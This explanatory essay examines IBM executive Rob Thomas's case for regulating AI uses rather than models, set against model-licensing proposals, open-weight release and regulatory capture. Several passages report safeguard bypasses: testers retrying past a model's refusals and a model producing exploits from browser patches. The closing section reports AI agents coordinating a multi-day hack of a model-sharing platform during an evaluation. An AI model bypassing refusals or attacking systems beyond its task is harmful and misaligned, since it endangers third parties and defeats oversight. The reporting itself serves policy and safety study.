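# Rob Thomas on regulating the uses of AI rather than the models

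## Who Rob Thomas is and what he has said about AI rules

Rob Thomas is senior vice president of software and chief commercial officer at IBM. He runs its software business and is responsible for its revenue and profit worldwide, according to *Rob Thomas*, Vanderbilt University's profile of its former student. He has worked at IBM for more than 20 years, in consulting, microelectronics and software, and spent several of those years in Tokyo, according to Fortune's *Rob Thomas*.

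IBM's settled position is that governments should regulate risky uses of AI and should not require a licence for the underlying models. It calls this "precision regulation". Thomas sells the software that such laws would affect. He often speaks in public about AI, but much less often about what the law should be.

### Rules on models and rules on uses

A model is the trained AI system itself. An application, or use, is a model put to a particular purpose. An example from IBM Community (2024), a forum run by the company, is image recognition, which can power the filters in a photo app or screen passengers at an airport. If the same model did both jobs, a mistake in the app would spoil a picture, but a mistake at the airport might let a weapon through or get an innocent traveller detained.

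Under use-based regulation, the duties depend on what the AI is used for. The airport might have to measure how often the system errs and keep a trained person at the screen, while the maker of the photo app would have to do little or nothing. Model-based regulation instead sets duties according to features of the model, such as how much computing power went into training it. The company that built the model might have to test it and report the results before anyone knew whether it would be used in an airport or a photo app. A licensing regime goes further by requiring developers to get government permission before they build or release certain models.

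Model-based rules tend to burden the developer, which builds the model, while use-based rules fall mainly on the deployer, which puts it to work. Use-based rules are easy to apply to image recognition, since its uses are few and familiar. They are harder to apply to a model that can write code, give medical advice and plan a journey, because nobody can list its uses in advance.

### What Thomas has said, and what his colleagues have said

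No interview, talk or signed article has turned up in which Thomas directly says that the law should govern uses of AI and leave models alone, but IBM and some of his colleagues have taken that position. Paul Burton, general manager of IBM Asia-Pacific, told the Taipei Times (2024) that one good principle is "not to regulate the development of technology" but to regulate its use. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, made a similar point in Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*. He said banking regulators did not treat AI as a different technology and were always going to regulate the use case, whether payments or customer service.

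Thomas came closest to endorsing rules on the uses of AI rather than the models in April 2024, shortly after the European Parliament approved the EU AI Act. In *AI is pervasive. Here's when we'll see its real economic benefits materialize*, Thomas (2024) wrote that IBM welcomed the law and its "balanced, risk-based approach". This praise fits IBM's policy because the Act sorts many AI systems by what people use them for, but it still falls some way short of endorsing that policy. The Act also places duties on general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many tasks and go into many products, and Thomas did not comment on that part.

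In an interview with BCG, the consulting firm, at Davos in January 2024, Thomas also said that IBM advises clients to start with the use case and then find the right technology for it. Although this puts uses first, it is advice on buying software, and a person could follow it and still want governments to license the most powerful models.

His book is the most likely place for a fuller statement. In *AI Value Creators*, a handbook for business readers, Thomas, Zikopoulos and Soule (2025), who all work at IBM, write that they "intentionally avoided" the detail of AI-specific regulations because these are vast and change too quickly for print. They did include a short passage headed "What to Regulate—Our Point of View", though any position it takes is a joint one. His conference talks add little. IBM's *BofA Global A.I. Conference 2023* (2023) lists a talk he gave in September 2023 but has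 no transcript.

His other policy remarks concern openness, regulatory capture and the amount of regulation. In June 2024 he spoke with the writer Malcolm Gladwell for Smart Talks with IBM's *AI & the Productivity Paradox* (2024), and used a comparison to the railroads to warn against rules shaped around one or two AI companies. In January 2025 he said in Futurum Group's *IBM's Rob Thomas on Generative AI, LLMs, and the Path to Value* that he hoped for less regulation under the incoming Trump administration. Thomas (2026) argued in *Open Source, After Mythos* that openness becomes a practical matter once a technology turns into infrastructure. Someone who opposed any AI law could say all of this too, so these remarks can't replace the missing statement on regulating uses.

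Thomas was more specific about what a customer should expect from an AI system. He told Gladwell about a tool that IBM built with the Spanish football club Sevilla to find overlooked players. He said any such system must be able to show why it made a recommendation: which model it used, what data went in, and whether the same data would produce the same answer again. Thomas offered this as good practice, but a legislator could make it a legal duty for banks that use AI to screen loan applicants.

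### Guardrails and fear

At Davos in January 2025, Thomas said, "We need the right guardrails," and then turned to what AI could do for productivity (TIME, 2025). He did not say which guardrails he meant. He was endorsing limits of some kind, but "guardrails" could mean a licence for models, a rule on medical chatbots or a company's own internal checks.

In May 2023 Thomas responded to fears about jobs by saying that managers who use AI will replace managers who do not, a remark reported by Fortune (2023). By October 2026 he was criticizing the industry's own marketing. At a summit for executives held by the investment firm Sierra Ventures, he said that "scaring the customers is a bad idea" and would not be good for anybody's business, though "obviously we should have the right safeguards". These quotations come from the profile *Robert Thomas* on CEOInterviews.AI, a site that prepares its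 transcripts and quotations with AI assistance and human checks. No recording or official transcript was available to check them against, so their exact wording is somewhat uncertain.

This is plausible enough as a claim about selling software, but it does not bear on whether the warnings are true. A frightening statement about a product can be accurate even if it reduces sales, and lawmakers need to know whether it is accurate.

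Thomas's remarks on error bear more directly on whether to regulate uses or models. In Six Five Media's *The View From Davos with IBM's Rob Thomas* (2026), he said that because humans get a lot of things wrong, "the fact that AI makes a mistake is not a valid excuse" for a company to hold back. Human performance is a fair standard for many single tasks, and how much error is tolerable plainly depends on the task, which suits a use-based approach. But a thousand companies running the same model may all make the same mistake, which a thousand clerks would not, and that is a reason to look at the model as well.

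### The productivity argument

Behind the complaint about fear is an economic argument that Thomas has repeated since at least January 2024. He calls it an old equation from macro investing:

GDP growth = population growth + productivity growth + debt growth

Thomas argues that populations have stopped growing in many countries and that borrowing has become more expensive after some 15 years of very low interest rates. He thinks economic growth must therefore come from higher productivity, and that AI is the best way to raise it. He described a "productivity paradox" to Gladwell, in which people fear that AI will ruin them when it may be "the only thing that can save us".

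Suppose, for illustration, that population and debt each contribute 0.5 points of growth a year and productivity contributes 1.4, the rate Thomas quotes for the United States from a McKinsey report. The economy then grows by 2.4 percent a year. If the contributions of population and debt both fall to zero, growth drops to 1.4 percent, and productivity growth has to rise by one point for the economy's growth to return to 2.4 percent.

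Economists usually do the sum differently. Output equals hours worked times output per hour, so for small changes:

GDP growth ≈ growth in hours worked + growth in output per hour

Debt has no separate term here because including one would count the same growth twice. If a company borrows to buy machines, the benefit already appears as higher output per hour. If borrowing lifts spending and firms hire more people, it appears as more hours. The debt term in Thomas's version also can't be the plain growth rate of debt, because if debt grew by 5 percent a year, the other two figures above would give GDP growth of 6.9 percent. Hours are a better measure than population, since a country whose population isn't growing can still work more if more of its adults take jobs.

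His main point survives the correction. The table starts with GDP at 100 and follows it for 20 years.

| Growth in hours | Growth in output per hour | GDP growth | GDP after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 146 |
| 0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 132 |
| 0% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 146 |
| 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 164 |

Once hours stop growing, output per hour has to grow half a percentage point faster to keep the economy growing as fast as before. Thomas told the Futurum Group that small differences in growth add up, comparing 2 percent with 2.5 or 3.

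The claim that AI will supply the missing growth is empirical and does not follow from the equation, and Thomas is more careful about it than his slogan suggests. In January 2026 he told Six Five Media that operating margins at the large American companies in the S&P 500 index had risen from 13 percent in 2019 to 19 percent, but said he was not sure that AI had driven the rise. He has also said that by October 2026 IBM, his own company, had cut six billion dollars from its back-office costs by using AI to automate repetitive tasks. But a saving at one firm raises GDP only if the people and money it frees produce something else. If 90 hours of work now yield what 100 hours used to, output per hour has risen by 11 percent but total output has not changed. Thomas expects new jobs to appear eventually, as they did after earlier technologies, and his argument about growth depends on those jobs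 appearing.

If he is right about AI, restrictive rules have an economic cost, which can be roughly estimated from the table. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth (the step from the second row to the third), a law that delays the gain by two years leaves GDP about 1 percent lower than it would have been, until the economy makes up the lost time. That is a large loss for a rule that prevents little harm, but it may be worth accepting to prevent a disaster. Giving up 1 percent of a year's output breaks even, on average, if it removes a 2 percent chance of losing half of that output.

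However, a government cannot conclude from this argument that rules on uses are better. Thomas guessed in his talk with Gladwell that only five to ten companies in the world train models, while AI would affect every business. A licence for models would directly bind those few developers, while rules on uses could apply to thousands of banks, hospitals and employers, whose compliance costs would also reduce productivity. But a licence that delays a model also delays everything people would have built on it, including harmless uses such as a photo filter. The balance between these effects depends on how long the licence takes and how many uses the law treats as risky, and the growth equation cannot be used to estimate either.

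### What IBM sells

IBM stands to gain from the policy it recommends. Its AI customers are mostly businesses, and Millward (2026), in *IBM CEO Krishna*, puts its AI business at more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue in the first quarter of 2026. IBM builds its own Granite models and also lets customers run other open-source models. Thomas presents this choice as protection against dependence on a single supplier. He said at Davos in 2025 that openness makes technology safer and has "a positive commercial aspect". A licensing regime that kept some open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) off the market would reduce the range of models IBM can offer.

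IBM also sells help with complying with AI rules. Its product watsonx.governance lets organisations oversee the AI they use, and an IBM brochure presents governance as a "safety net" for companies that want to adopt AI quickly. Darío Gil, then IBM's head of research, said in Futurum Group's *The Six Five Insider at IBM Think* (2023), an interview he gave alongside Thomas, that a new regulatory framework is one reason a customer has to keep managing a model after building it. There is still demand for this help. In a survey published by IBM (2026), two-thirds of technology chiefs said they are accountable for AI systems they do not fully control, and Gayton (2026), in *IBM's enterprise AI operating model takes shape*, lists governance among the main parts of what IBM now offers businesses.

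Much of the record of Thomas's views is marketing. The conversation with Gladwell is labeled as a paid IBM advertisement, and IBM gives the book away through its *Unlock AI Value Creation*.

Strict rules on uses could both help and hurt IBM's sales, though. Thomas likes to cite Sport Clips, a chain of hair salons that uses IBM software to help recruit stylists. The EU AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, so strict rules on uses would apply to IBM's own customers. They would have more reason to buy governance software and perhaps less reason to buy the hiring tool.

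None of this settles whether the argument for regulating uses is sound, since that doesn't depend on who makes it. A speaker's interest is a good reason to check claims that rest on their word, such as the savings in IBM's back office, to ask what they have left out, and to see who else holds the view. An academic paper, *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), recommends that regulation target use cases and impact rather than the technical specification of AI systems. But it leaves room for some rules on models. It advises regulators to use technical proxies, which are measurable features such as training compute that stand in for risk, sparingly and only after weighing the alternatives.

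## How IBM's rules on uses would work

Thomas's colleagues worked out the details of precision regulation. IBM first used the phrase about harmful online content and then about facial recognition. In IBM's *“Precision Regulation” and Facial Recognition*, Christina Montgomery, then the company's chief privacy officer, and Ryan Hagemann of its policy team proposed banning some uses outright, such as mass surveillance and racial profiling. For most others, they wanted the organisation running the system to get people's consent. In a January 2020 paper for IBM, Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc extended the approach to AI in general and turned it into a procedure.

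### From a use to a duty

A company starts with the intended use and estimates how badly the system could hurt someone and how likely that is. Hagemann and Leclerc say the company should consider what the system is for, who will use it, how heavily they will rely on it and how much it does on its own. A quick appraisal is enough for a low-risk use. For a high-risk use, the company must make a deeper assessment, document it in detail, keep the records for a minimum period and make them auditable.

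The result determines how strictly five "policy imperatives" apply:

1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official who is accountable for the company's compliance.
2. Apply different rules to different risks, starting with the assessment above.
3. Tell people what the AI is for. This does not extend to source code or trade secrets.
4. Make sure the system can explain any result that could seriously affect someone, and keep audit trails of its training and input data.
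5. Test for bias before the system goes on sale, and retest it in use where needed.

The last step is to decide who owes each duty. The 2020 paper uses the terms "providers" and "owners", roughly the developers and deployers of later documents, and one company can be both. Montgomery later gave the principle behind the split in her written answers to senators, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), where she said rules should fall on those "best equipped to remediate problems". It is not always obvious who that is. Montgomery and Rossi pointed out in *IBM Response to NIST RFI* (2021) that many of IBM's own products are general-purpose tools that clients train further on their own data. If the new data can change how the system behaves, the client may be the one who should test it for bias.

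IBM has changed its position on how much of this should be compulsory. In 2020 it wanted companies to test for bias under agreed standards, without "cumbersome" new AI-specific requirements, and suggested some protection from liability for those that certified their compliance. In May 2023 Montgomery asked Congress to require impact assessments for higher-risk uses. By February 2025, in *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), a letter to the US government that Montgomery signed, IBM was calling the assessments "voluntary" and opposing mandatory third-party audits.

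### Restaurants and credit

In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), Montgomery told the Senate that a chatbot recommending restaurants affects society differently from a system supporting credit decisions. Both could run on the same model, with one company using it in a dining app and a bank using it to help decide on loans.

IBM gives no formula for comparing them, but invented figures can show how severity and likelihood combine. If one restaurant suggestion in 20 is bad and wastes $20, the expected harm is $1 per suggestion. If the bank wrongly refuses one applicant in 50 and each refusal costs that person $10,000, the expected harm is $200 per application. The credit use is then 200 times as risky for each person it affects, though a million suggestions would cause the same total harm as 5,000 loan applications, $1 million. IBM would still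 put the bank in the higher class, because it classifies uses by what a decision does to an individual. The 2025 letter reserves the closest attention for a "consequential decision", meaning one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on a consumer in a listed high-risk area.

This is roughly how the 2020 paper and Montgomery's 2023 testimony would divide the duties:

| Duty | Restaurant suggestions | Credit decisions | Who bears it |
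|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | Quick check | Detailed, documented assessment | Developer and deployer |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Yes, if they chat with it | Yes | Deployer |
| Explain the result | No | Yes, with records | Mainly the deployer |
| Assess the impact, including bias | No | Yes | Mainly the deployer |
| Monitor and retest | Little or none | Yes | Mainly the deployer |
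| Disclose the model's training data, development and performance | Yes | Yes | Developer |

In written answers, Montgomery leaves enforcement to existing agencies with technical expertise. Individuals would get no new right to sue under the AI rules, and federal law would override state laws on the same concerns.

Much of the law and oversight needed for the bank already exists. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in lending and entitles people to reasons when a lender turns them down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the banking regulators and other agencies enforce it. Montgomery and Rossi also praised SR 11-7, guidance for banks on managing the risks of any quantitative model, whether or not it used AI. The dining app would mostly face general consumer law, under which the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims.

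Lending law is already so developed that IBM's policy might add little to it. The 2025 letter calls for government regulation only where existing law leaves a gap, which could mean some extra documentation for the bank.

The policy also depends on agencies that may not be able to do the job. At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Chris Coons said that existing regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). She still opposed creating a new AI agency, saying she did not want to slow action on present risks. Her worry is reasonable, but giving the existing agencies more staff and powers would also take an act of Congress.

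### Duties that come with the model

The last row of the table is the same for both uses. Montgomery told the Senate that the law should require developers to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. This duty would apply whether the developer's customers used the model to lend money or to recommend noodles. It is a light form of model-based regulation, because the duty does not grow with the model's computing power or capabilities and the developer doesn't need permission to proceed.

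This is slightly at odds with IBM's usual account of its policy. In the same testimony, Montgomery urged Congress to govern specific uses of AI rather than "regulating the technology itself", and IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models* calls for a framework focused on deployers. The two can be reconciled if disclosure is meant to support the rules on uses, since a bank can't assess a model it knows nothing about.

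IBM's policy would also make developers liable. In October 2023 Krishna condensed the policy into three tenets, published in Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023): governments should regulate AI risk rather than algorithms, make those who create and deploy AI accountable, and support open innovation instead of a licensing regime. Under the second tenet, a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be liable for the harm.

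Krishna said in Politico's *IBM CEO* that developers would be responsible for flaws in their systems and deployers for how they use them. If a model had a hidden defect that skewed a bank's loan decisions, the model's developer would be responsible. The bank would be responsible if it used a model meant for recommending restaurants to judge borrowers without testing it first. Blame is harder to divide when a bank retrains a slightly flawed model on its own slightly skewed records, and the tenets have no rule for that case.

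They don't say how to enforce liability either. In written answers, Montgomery says that existing common law is mostly enough and that AI needs no new liability framework. Krishna mainly asks Congress not to repeat Section 230, the 1996 law that protects internet platforms from being sued over what their users post. In a version of the tenets, he warns against another broad shield "irrespective of reasonable care". IBM suggested a narrower protection in 2020, which would cover only companies that met recognised standards.

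Krishna admitted to Politico that IBM would face some legal risk under these rules. He thought the risk was limited because IBM mainly builds models for other companies, which have a financial interest in obeying the law. Developers of public chatbots would face more risk.

By 2024 Krishna was saying that people who develop models should be accountable "for what the models can do", as Jacobino quotes him in *Why IBM's CEO says don't regulate AI technology*. Montgomery had briefly gone further at the 2023 hearing. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools should require a licence, she replied, "some of them, potentially, yes", before returning to the need to define risks. Graham was interrupting her repeatedly, so her answer deserves little weight, and five months later Krishna's third tenet ruled out a licensing regime.

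### Did nobody license chips?

Krishna cites chip regulation as a precedent for the first tenet. He says the United States has "never licensed the invention of new chips" and instead regulates when, where and how people use them.

The point about invention is fair, since an engineer needs no permit to design a faster processor. But US export controls target advanced chips based on their performance. A chip above the threshold may need a licence for certain destinations even if the buyer only wants to use it to recommend restaurants. The controls are partly about use, because the destination and the buyer also matter, but they apply only if the chip is powerful enough.

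IBM has itself asked for such controls. In its 2025 letter, it suggests limiting how many GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, certain countries could operate in parallel in one data centre or region. This limit would apply whatever the chips were computing. IBM also asks for clearer terms for an export exception called "Low Processing Performance". The facial recognition essay called for the government to add facial recognition technology to its export control list, especially products that can match one face against many.

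If AI were regulated as chips have been, developers could train any model they liked but might need a licence to export the most capable ones. The precedent doesn't support requiring a licence to sell a model at home. For open-weight models, though, the distinction between export and domestic sale hardly helps, because anyone abroad can download them. A licence to export such a model would in practice be a licence to release it, which IBM opposes. The 2025 letter avoids this by proposing that future export controls cover hardware but not model weights. The history of chips doesn't justify that exemption, though there may be other good reasons for it.

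Montgomery also compared AI to a wrench, which can be used to assemble a desk or an airplane, with rules that depend on the product. The comparison works well for the dining app and the bank, but less well when the tool can make some decisions itself or when a defect in it can pass unnoticed into everything its buyers make.

### Uses that nobody listed

Senator Mazie Hirono raised the most obvious difficulty at the hearing, which is that the same AI tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. She said she did not see how a rule based on uses would distinguish the two. Her time ran out before Montgomery could reply, but the answer in the written testimony is that a risk-based approach covers any application, including unforeseen ones.

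That is plausible when a company builds a product around a new use, because the company has to assess the product before launch. With a general chatbot, the user chooses the use, and the company may find out later or not at all.

Montgomery also wanted clear definitions of high-risk uses, so that companies would know which rules applied to them. A list provides that certainty but misses whatever its drafters didn't think of. Drafters also disagree about what belongs on it, as NAIAC (2023), a federal advisory committee on AI that included Montgomery, acknowledged. Broad labels don't solve the problem, because one label can cover uses with different risks. *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, by the AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM co-founded, contrasts summarising a restaurant menu with summarising a patient's symptoms.

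IBM's procedure therefore relies heavily on companies to work out the risks of each use. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) finds that researchers have done significant work on cataloguing AI risks and testing models for them, but relatively little on identifying which risks matter for a particular use. Montgomery does ask, in her written answers, for a way to find harms that existing regulators cannot remedy, which would help once a new use was known.

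### One flaw, a thousand lenders

A deployer may also be too small to notice a flaw. Suppose that 1,000 lenders use the same model, and each considers 200 creditworthy applicants from one minority group. A flaw in the model raises the share refused from 10 to 12 percent. Each lender then refuses about 24 applicants instead of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. Together the lenders refuse about 24,000 instead of 20,000, and chance would rarely explain more than about 400 of the extra 4,000.

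Somebody has to combine the lenders' results to see the problem. IBM's 2020 paper says that every organisation involved in building and using a system shares responsibility for testing it, and Krishna's liability rule would give the developer a reason to look for the problem. But Montgomery and Rossi themselves warned that some risks appear so far downstream that developers struggle to manage them. Nothing in the 2020 paper, the 2023 testimony or the three tenets would require lenders to report their results to the developer or a regulator. Congress could add that requirement without licensing any models, and doing so would fit IBM's principle of giving each job to whoever is best placed to do it.

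### Buying a model unseen

IBM has a better answer for deployers who cannot inspect what they buy. It publishes AI FactSheets, which Montgomery compared to nutrition labels, and wants other developers to disclose similar information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how open they are about their models, gave IBM 95 out of 100. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. Some of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly included companies, but with an average of 40, many buyers are still poorly informed. Compulsory disclosure would help them, and it would be less of a burden on IBM than on its more secretive competitors.

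The bank would have to test how the model treats its own applicants, because even a good label would not show this. For anything the bank could not test, it would rely on the developer's claims, since IBM opposed compulsory independent audits in its 2025 letter.

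## Why Thomas and IBM oppose licensing models, and what safety advocates answer

A government could check a developer's claims itself by keeping a model off the market until it passed an inspection. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggested something similar to the Senate in May 2023. He said in his opening statement, printed in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported that at the same hearing he proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke such licences.

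Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues worked out the idea in detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted special rules for frontier models, which they defined as highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The rules would apply before anyone knew whether a particular model was dangerous. As a first rough test, they suggested the amount of computing power used in training.

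Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as the strictest of several measures. Governments would first help develop safety standards and require developers to report on their work. A regulator might then be allowed to fine companies that broke the standards. Licensing would be justified only for the riskiest activities, and only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and the other measures looked inadequate. They thought that licensing the AI systems of 2023 might be excessive.

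They described two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would work like drug approval: the developer would have to show that a model met the standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would come earlier, and might require the developer to protect the model from theft and assess the risks before training began.

### IBM's objection

IBM set out its case against licensing on December 5, 2023, the day it and Meta launched the AI Alliance. The group had about 50 founding members, including universities, startups and chipmakers, and was formed to promote open AI research and technology. It had not yet agreed on what "open" meant, but Sriram Raghavan of IBM Research told Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, that a working group would develop a position.

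In a post quoted in Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems*, Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab rejected "regulating technology rather than its application or creating an AI licensing regime". He argued that such policies would constrain open innovation, limit competition and even damage safety and security. He wrote that governments should regulate applications, whether the underlying model was open or closed.

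The quoted passage doesn't explain how a licence would make anyone less safe. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard had offered an explanation that July in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator that insisted on safety would therefore have to keep the full model away from the public and allow access only through a controlled service such as ChatGPT. A few companies would have the full model and everyone else would have a restricted version. Howard thought this imbalance would itself be dangerous if AI became as powerful as the supporters of licensing feared.

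Anderljung and colleagues wanted the assessed risk to decide how a developer could release a model, rather than requiring a guarantee. Many models would be released with safeguards, and some without restrictions. Howard's objection is stronger for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. A regulator that thought a model was safe only with its safeguards would have to refuse an open release.

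Howard also argued that licensing would make it harder for newcomers to compete. The fee is unlikely to be the main obstacle. He put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, so a hypothetical $5 million application would add only 5 percent. A year's delay would hurt newcomers more, and so would a refusal to allow open release, especially for a small company that hoped to attract users by giving its model away.

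### Dangers that come before any use

Anderljung and colleagues agreed that rules for particular sectors are valuable, but expected them to miss some of the most severe risks. A regulator can easily find a bank that uses AI to judge borrowers and require it to file an impact assessment, but a criminal who uses the same model to break into the bank's computers will not comply with such a rule.

The developer may not know that the model can help the criminal. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that particular abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, and that nobody can test for everything a general-purpose model might do. Users find more abilities after release by training the model on new data or connecting it to other software. A duty to test the model before release would at least give someone a reason to look for these abilities sooner.

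Howard answered that governments should protect the things an attacker needs. If someone could use a DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, the government could secure the printers, which he thought would be a much smaller job than controlling the world's computers. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, but in addition to rules on models. Howard's approach is most promising where attackers depend on a few suppliers. It is less promising for cyberattacks, because defenders would have to secure millions of computers, many running old software.

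### The railroads

Thomas's own objection is that AI companies could shape the rules to suit themselves. In his June 2024 conversation with Gladwell for Smart Talks with IBM, he said that the United States had created the Interstate Commerce Commission to protect farmers from the railroads' shipping charges, and that the railroad lobby then took it over and used it to raise prices. He feared the same would happen if a handful of companies had the technology and governments regulated AI "around the principles of those one or two companies". He said companies were in Washington every week trying to bring this about.

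Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, said in December 2023 that raising fears about open-source innovation was "a classic regulatory capture approach" (O'Brien, 2023, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*). He said Microsoft had long opposed open-source programs that competed with Windows and Office, and was now doing something similar with AI.

Thomas's history is roughly right, but Congress created the commission in 1887, not in the early 1900s as he said. The original law required railroad rates to be reasonable and banned secret rebates to favoured customers. The commission did not always side with the railroads in its early decades. In 1911, for example, it refused their request for a general rate increase.

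Its later history fits his account better. From 1920 the commission could set minimum as well as maximum rates, which limited price-cutting. From 1935 most interstate trucking companies needed its permission to operate, and existing carriers could object to a newcomer's application. This helped shield railroads and established truckers from competition. Farmers escaped part of the cost, because Congress exempted trucks carrying unprocessed farm produce. Congress loosened the controls in 1980 and abolished the commission in 1995. Historians still disagree about how early and how completely the railroads got their way.

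The story as Thomas told it is a poor argument for regulating uses rather than models. The commission began by regulating what railroads charged and how they treated customers, and it never licensed new locomotive designs. The closest modern equivalent would be an agency that supervises how banks lend or how employers hire, which is the kind of regulator IBM wants to rely on. If railroads could capture the agency that regulated their rates, banks could also capture one that regulates their use of AI in lending.

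Thomas would have had a better case with the trucks. Established companies can use licensing to keep a rival from starting, while a rule on conduct applies only once the rival is in business. If only five to ten companies train models, as Thomas guessed, they could also organise easily to influence a single licensing agency. The thousands of companies that use AI have more varied interests, although many already have trade associations and a regulator of their own.

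Anderljung and colleagues accepted much of this. They warned that regulators who lack expertise are easier to capture, and that regulation can strengthen companies already in the market. They suggested making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry, rotating staff and drawing on independent experts, all of which would reduce the risk of capture but not remove it.

OpenAI's position has also changed since 2023. Fortune (2025) described Altman's Senate testimony of May 2025 as "worlds away" from his earlier call for a licensing agency. This change makes it harder to say that the leading developers are committed to licensing, but capture is still a danger because an industry can also capture a regulator by keeping its rules weak. Thomas's warning applies to that kind of lobbying too.

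### Would openness make AI safer?

Thomas's remedy for capture was open source, which he told Gladwell "has to win". He returned to the subject in April 2026, after the AI company Anthropic announced a limited preview of its model Claude Mythos. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws at a level few human experts could match, and gave defenders access first.

In "Open Source, After Mythos", Thomas called restricting access "an understandable instinct" and wrote that "the risks are real". But he argued that no single company can foresee every failure or every way an enemy might use a system. Once other institutions depend on a technology, he wrote, security improves more often "through scrutiny than through concealment". He made a similar point at Davos in January 2025, when TIME reported him saying that if one person sees a bug, somebody else will help fix it.

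Thomas said openness works best alongside "serious governance" and active maintenance, and did not claim that it removes risk. He also wrote that the logic of open source increasingly applies "to the models themselves", and called openness "a design requirement". He didn't ask for a law imposing this requirement, but such a law would be model-based regulation because it would apply to models whatever people used them for.

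The comparison with software has two weaknesses. First, a programmer can read source code and follow what each instruction does, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way, so outsiders learn about a model mainly by running it, retraining it or studying its internal activity. Second, outsiders often lack other information about the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) analysed 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

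Repair is the harder problem. People who run ordinary software usually want updates that fix its flaws, because those flaws put them at risk. But a model that is good at breaking into computers puts other people at risk, so an attacker who has downloaded it has every reason to keep the old version.

Thomas is right that access helps researchers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said some of its own safety research depends on having a model's weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also notes that users can run open models privately and adapt them to particular tasks. But AISI warned that releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, while the developer of an open model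 can't do any of this for copies on other people's machines.

The safeguards on current open models are often weak. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

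AI also complicates the older case for open software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Firefox's openness may well have helped people find those flaws, but publishing the fixes early also showed an attacker where to look.

### A lead of a few months

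The case for restricting powerful models depends partly on how soon open models catch up with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Epoch AI and Raschka, 2026) compares the general ability of open models with that of the best closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (AISI and Barry) compares their hacking ability.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Ability measured | How far open-weight models were behind |
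|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | 93 days (177 for the best American model) |

AISI based its range on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

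A short gap between closed and open models supports Thomas's case in one way, because keeping a closed model from the public achieves less if an open one will soon have the same abilities. In June 2026, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* made this argument about the restrictions on Mythos. An American licence would also do little to restrict developers in China, who make several of the leading open models.

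But a gap of a few months can be valuable, and AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders. If defenders get access to a closed model four to seven months before an open model matches it, they have that long to find and fix the flaws such models can exploit. The benefit of waiting depends on how many flaws they can fix in that time. Getting that benefit doesn't necessarily require a licence, since Anthropic announced the limited preview of Mythos as its own initiative.

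### Harm before there is a deployer

Howard argued for regulating uses on the grounds that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Platformer reported that this happened during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. No organization such as a bank or hospital had deployed the agents, so rules for deployers would not have applied in the usual way.

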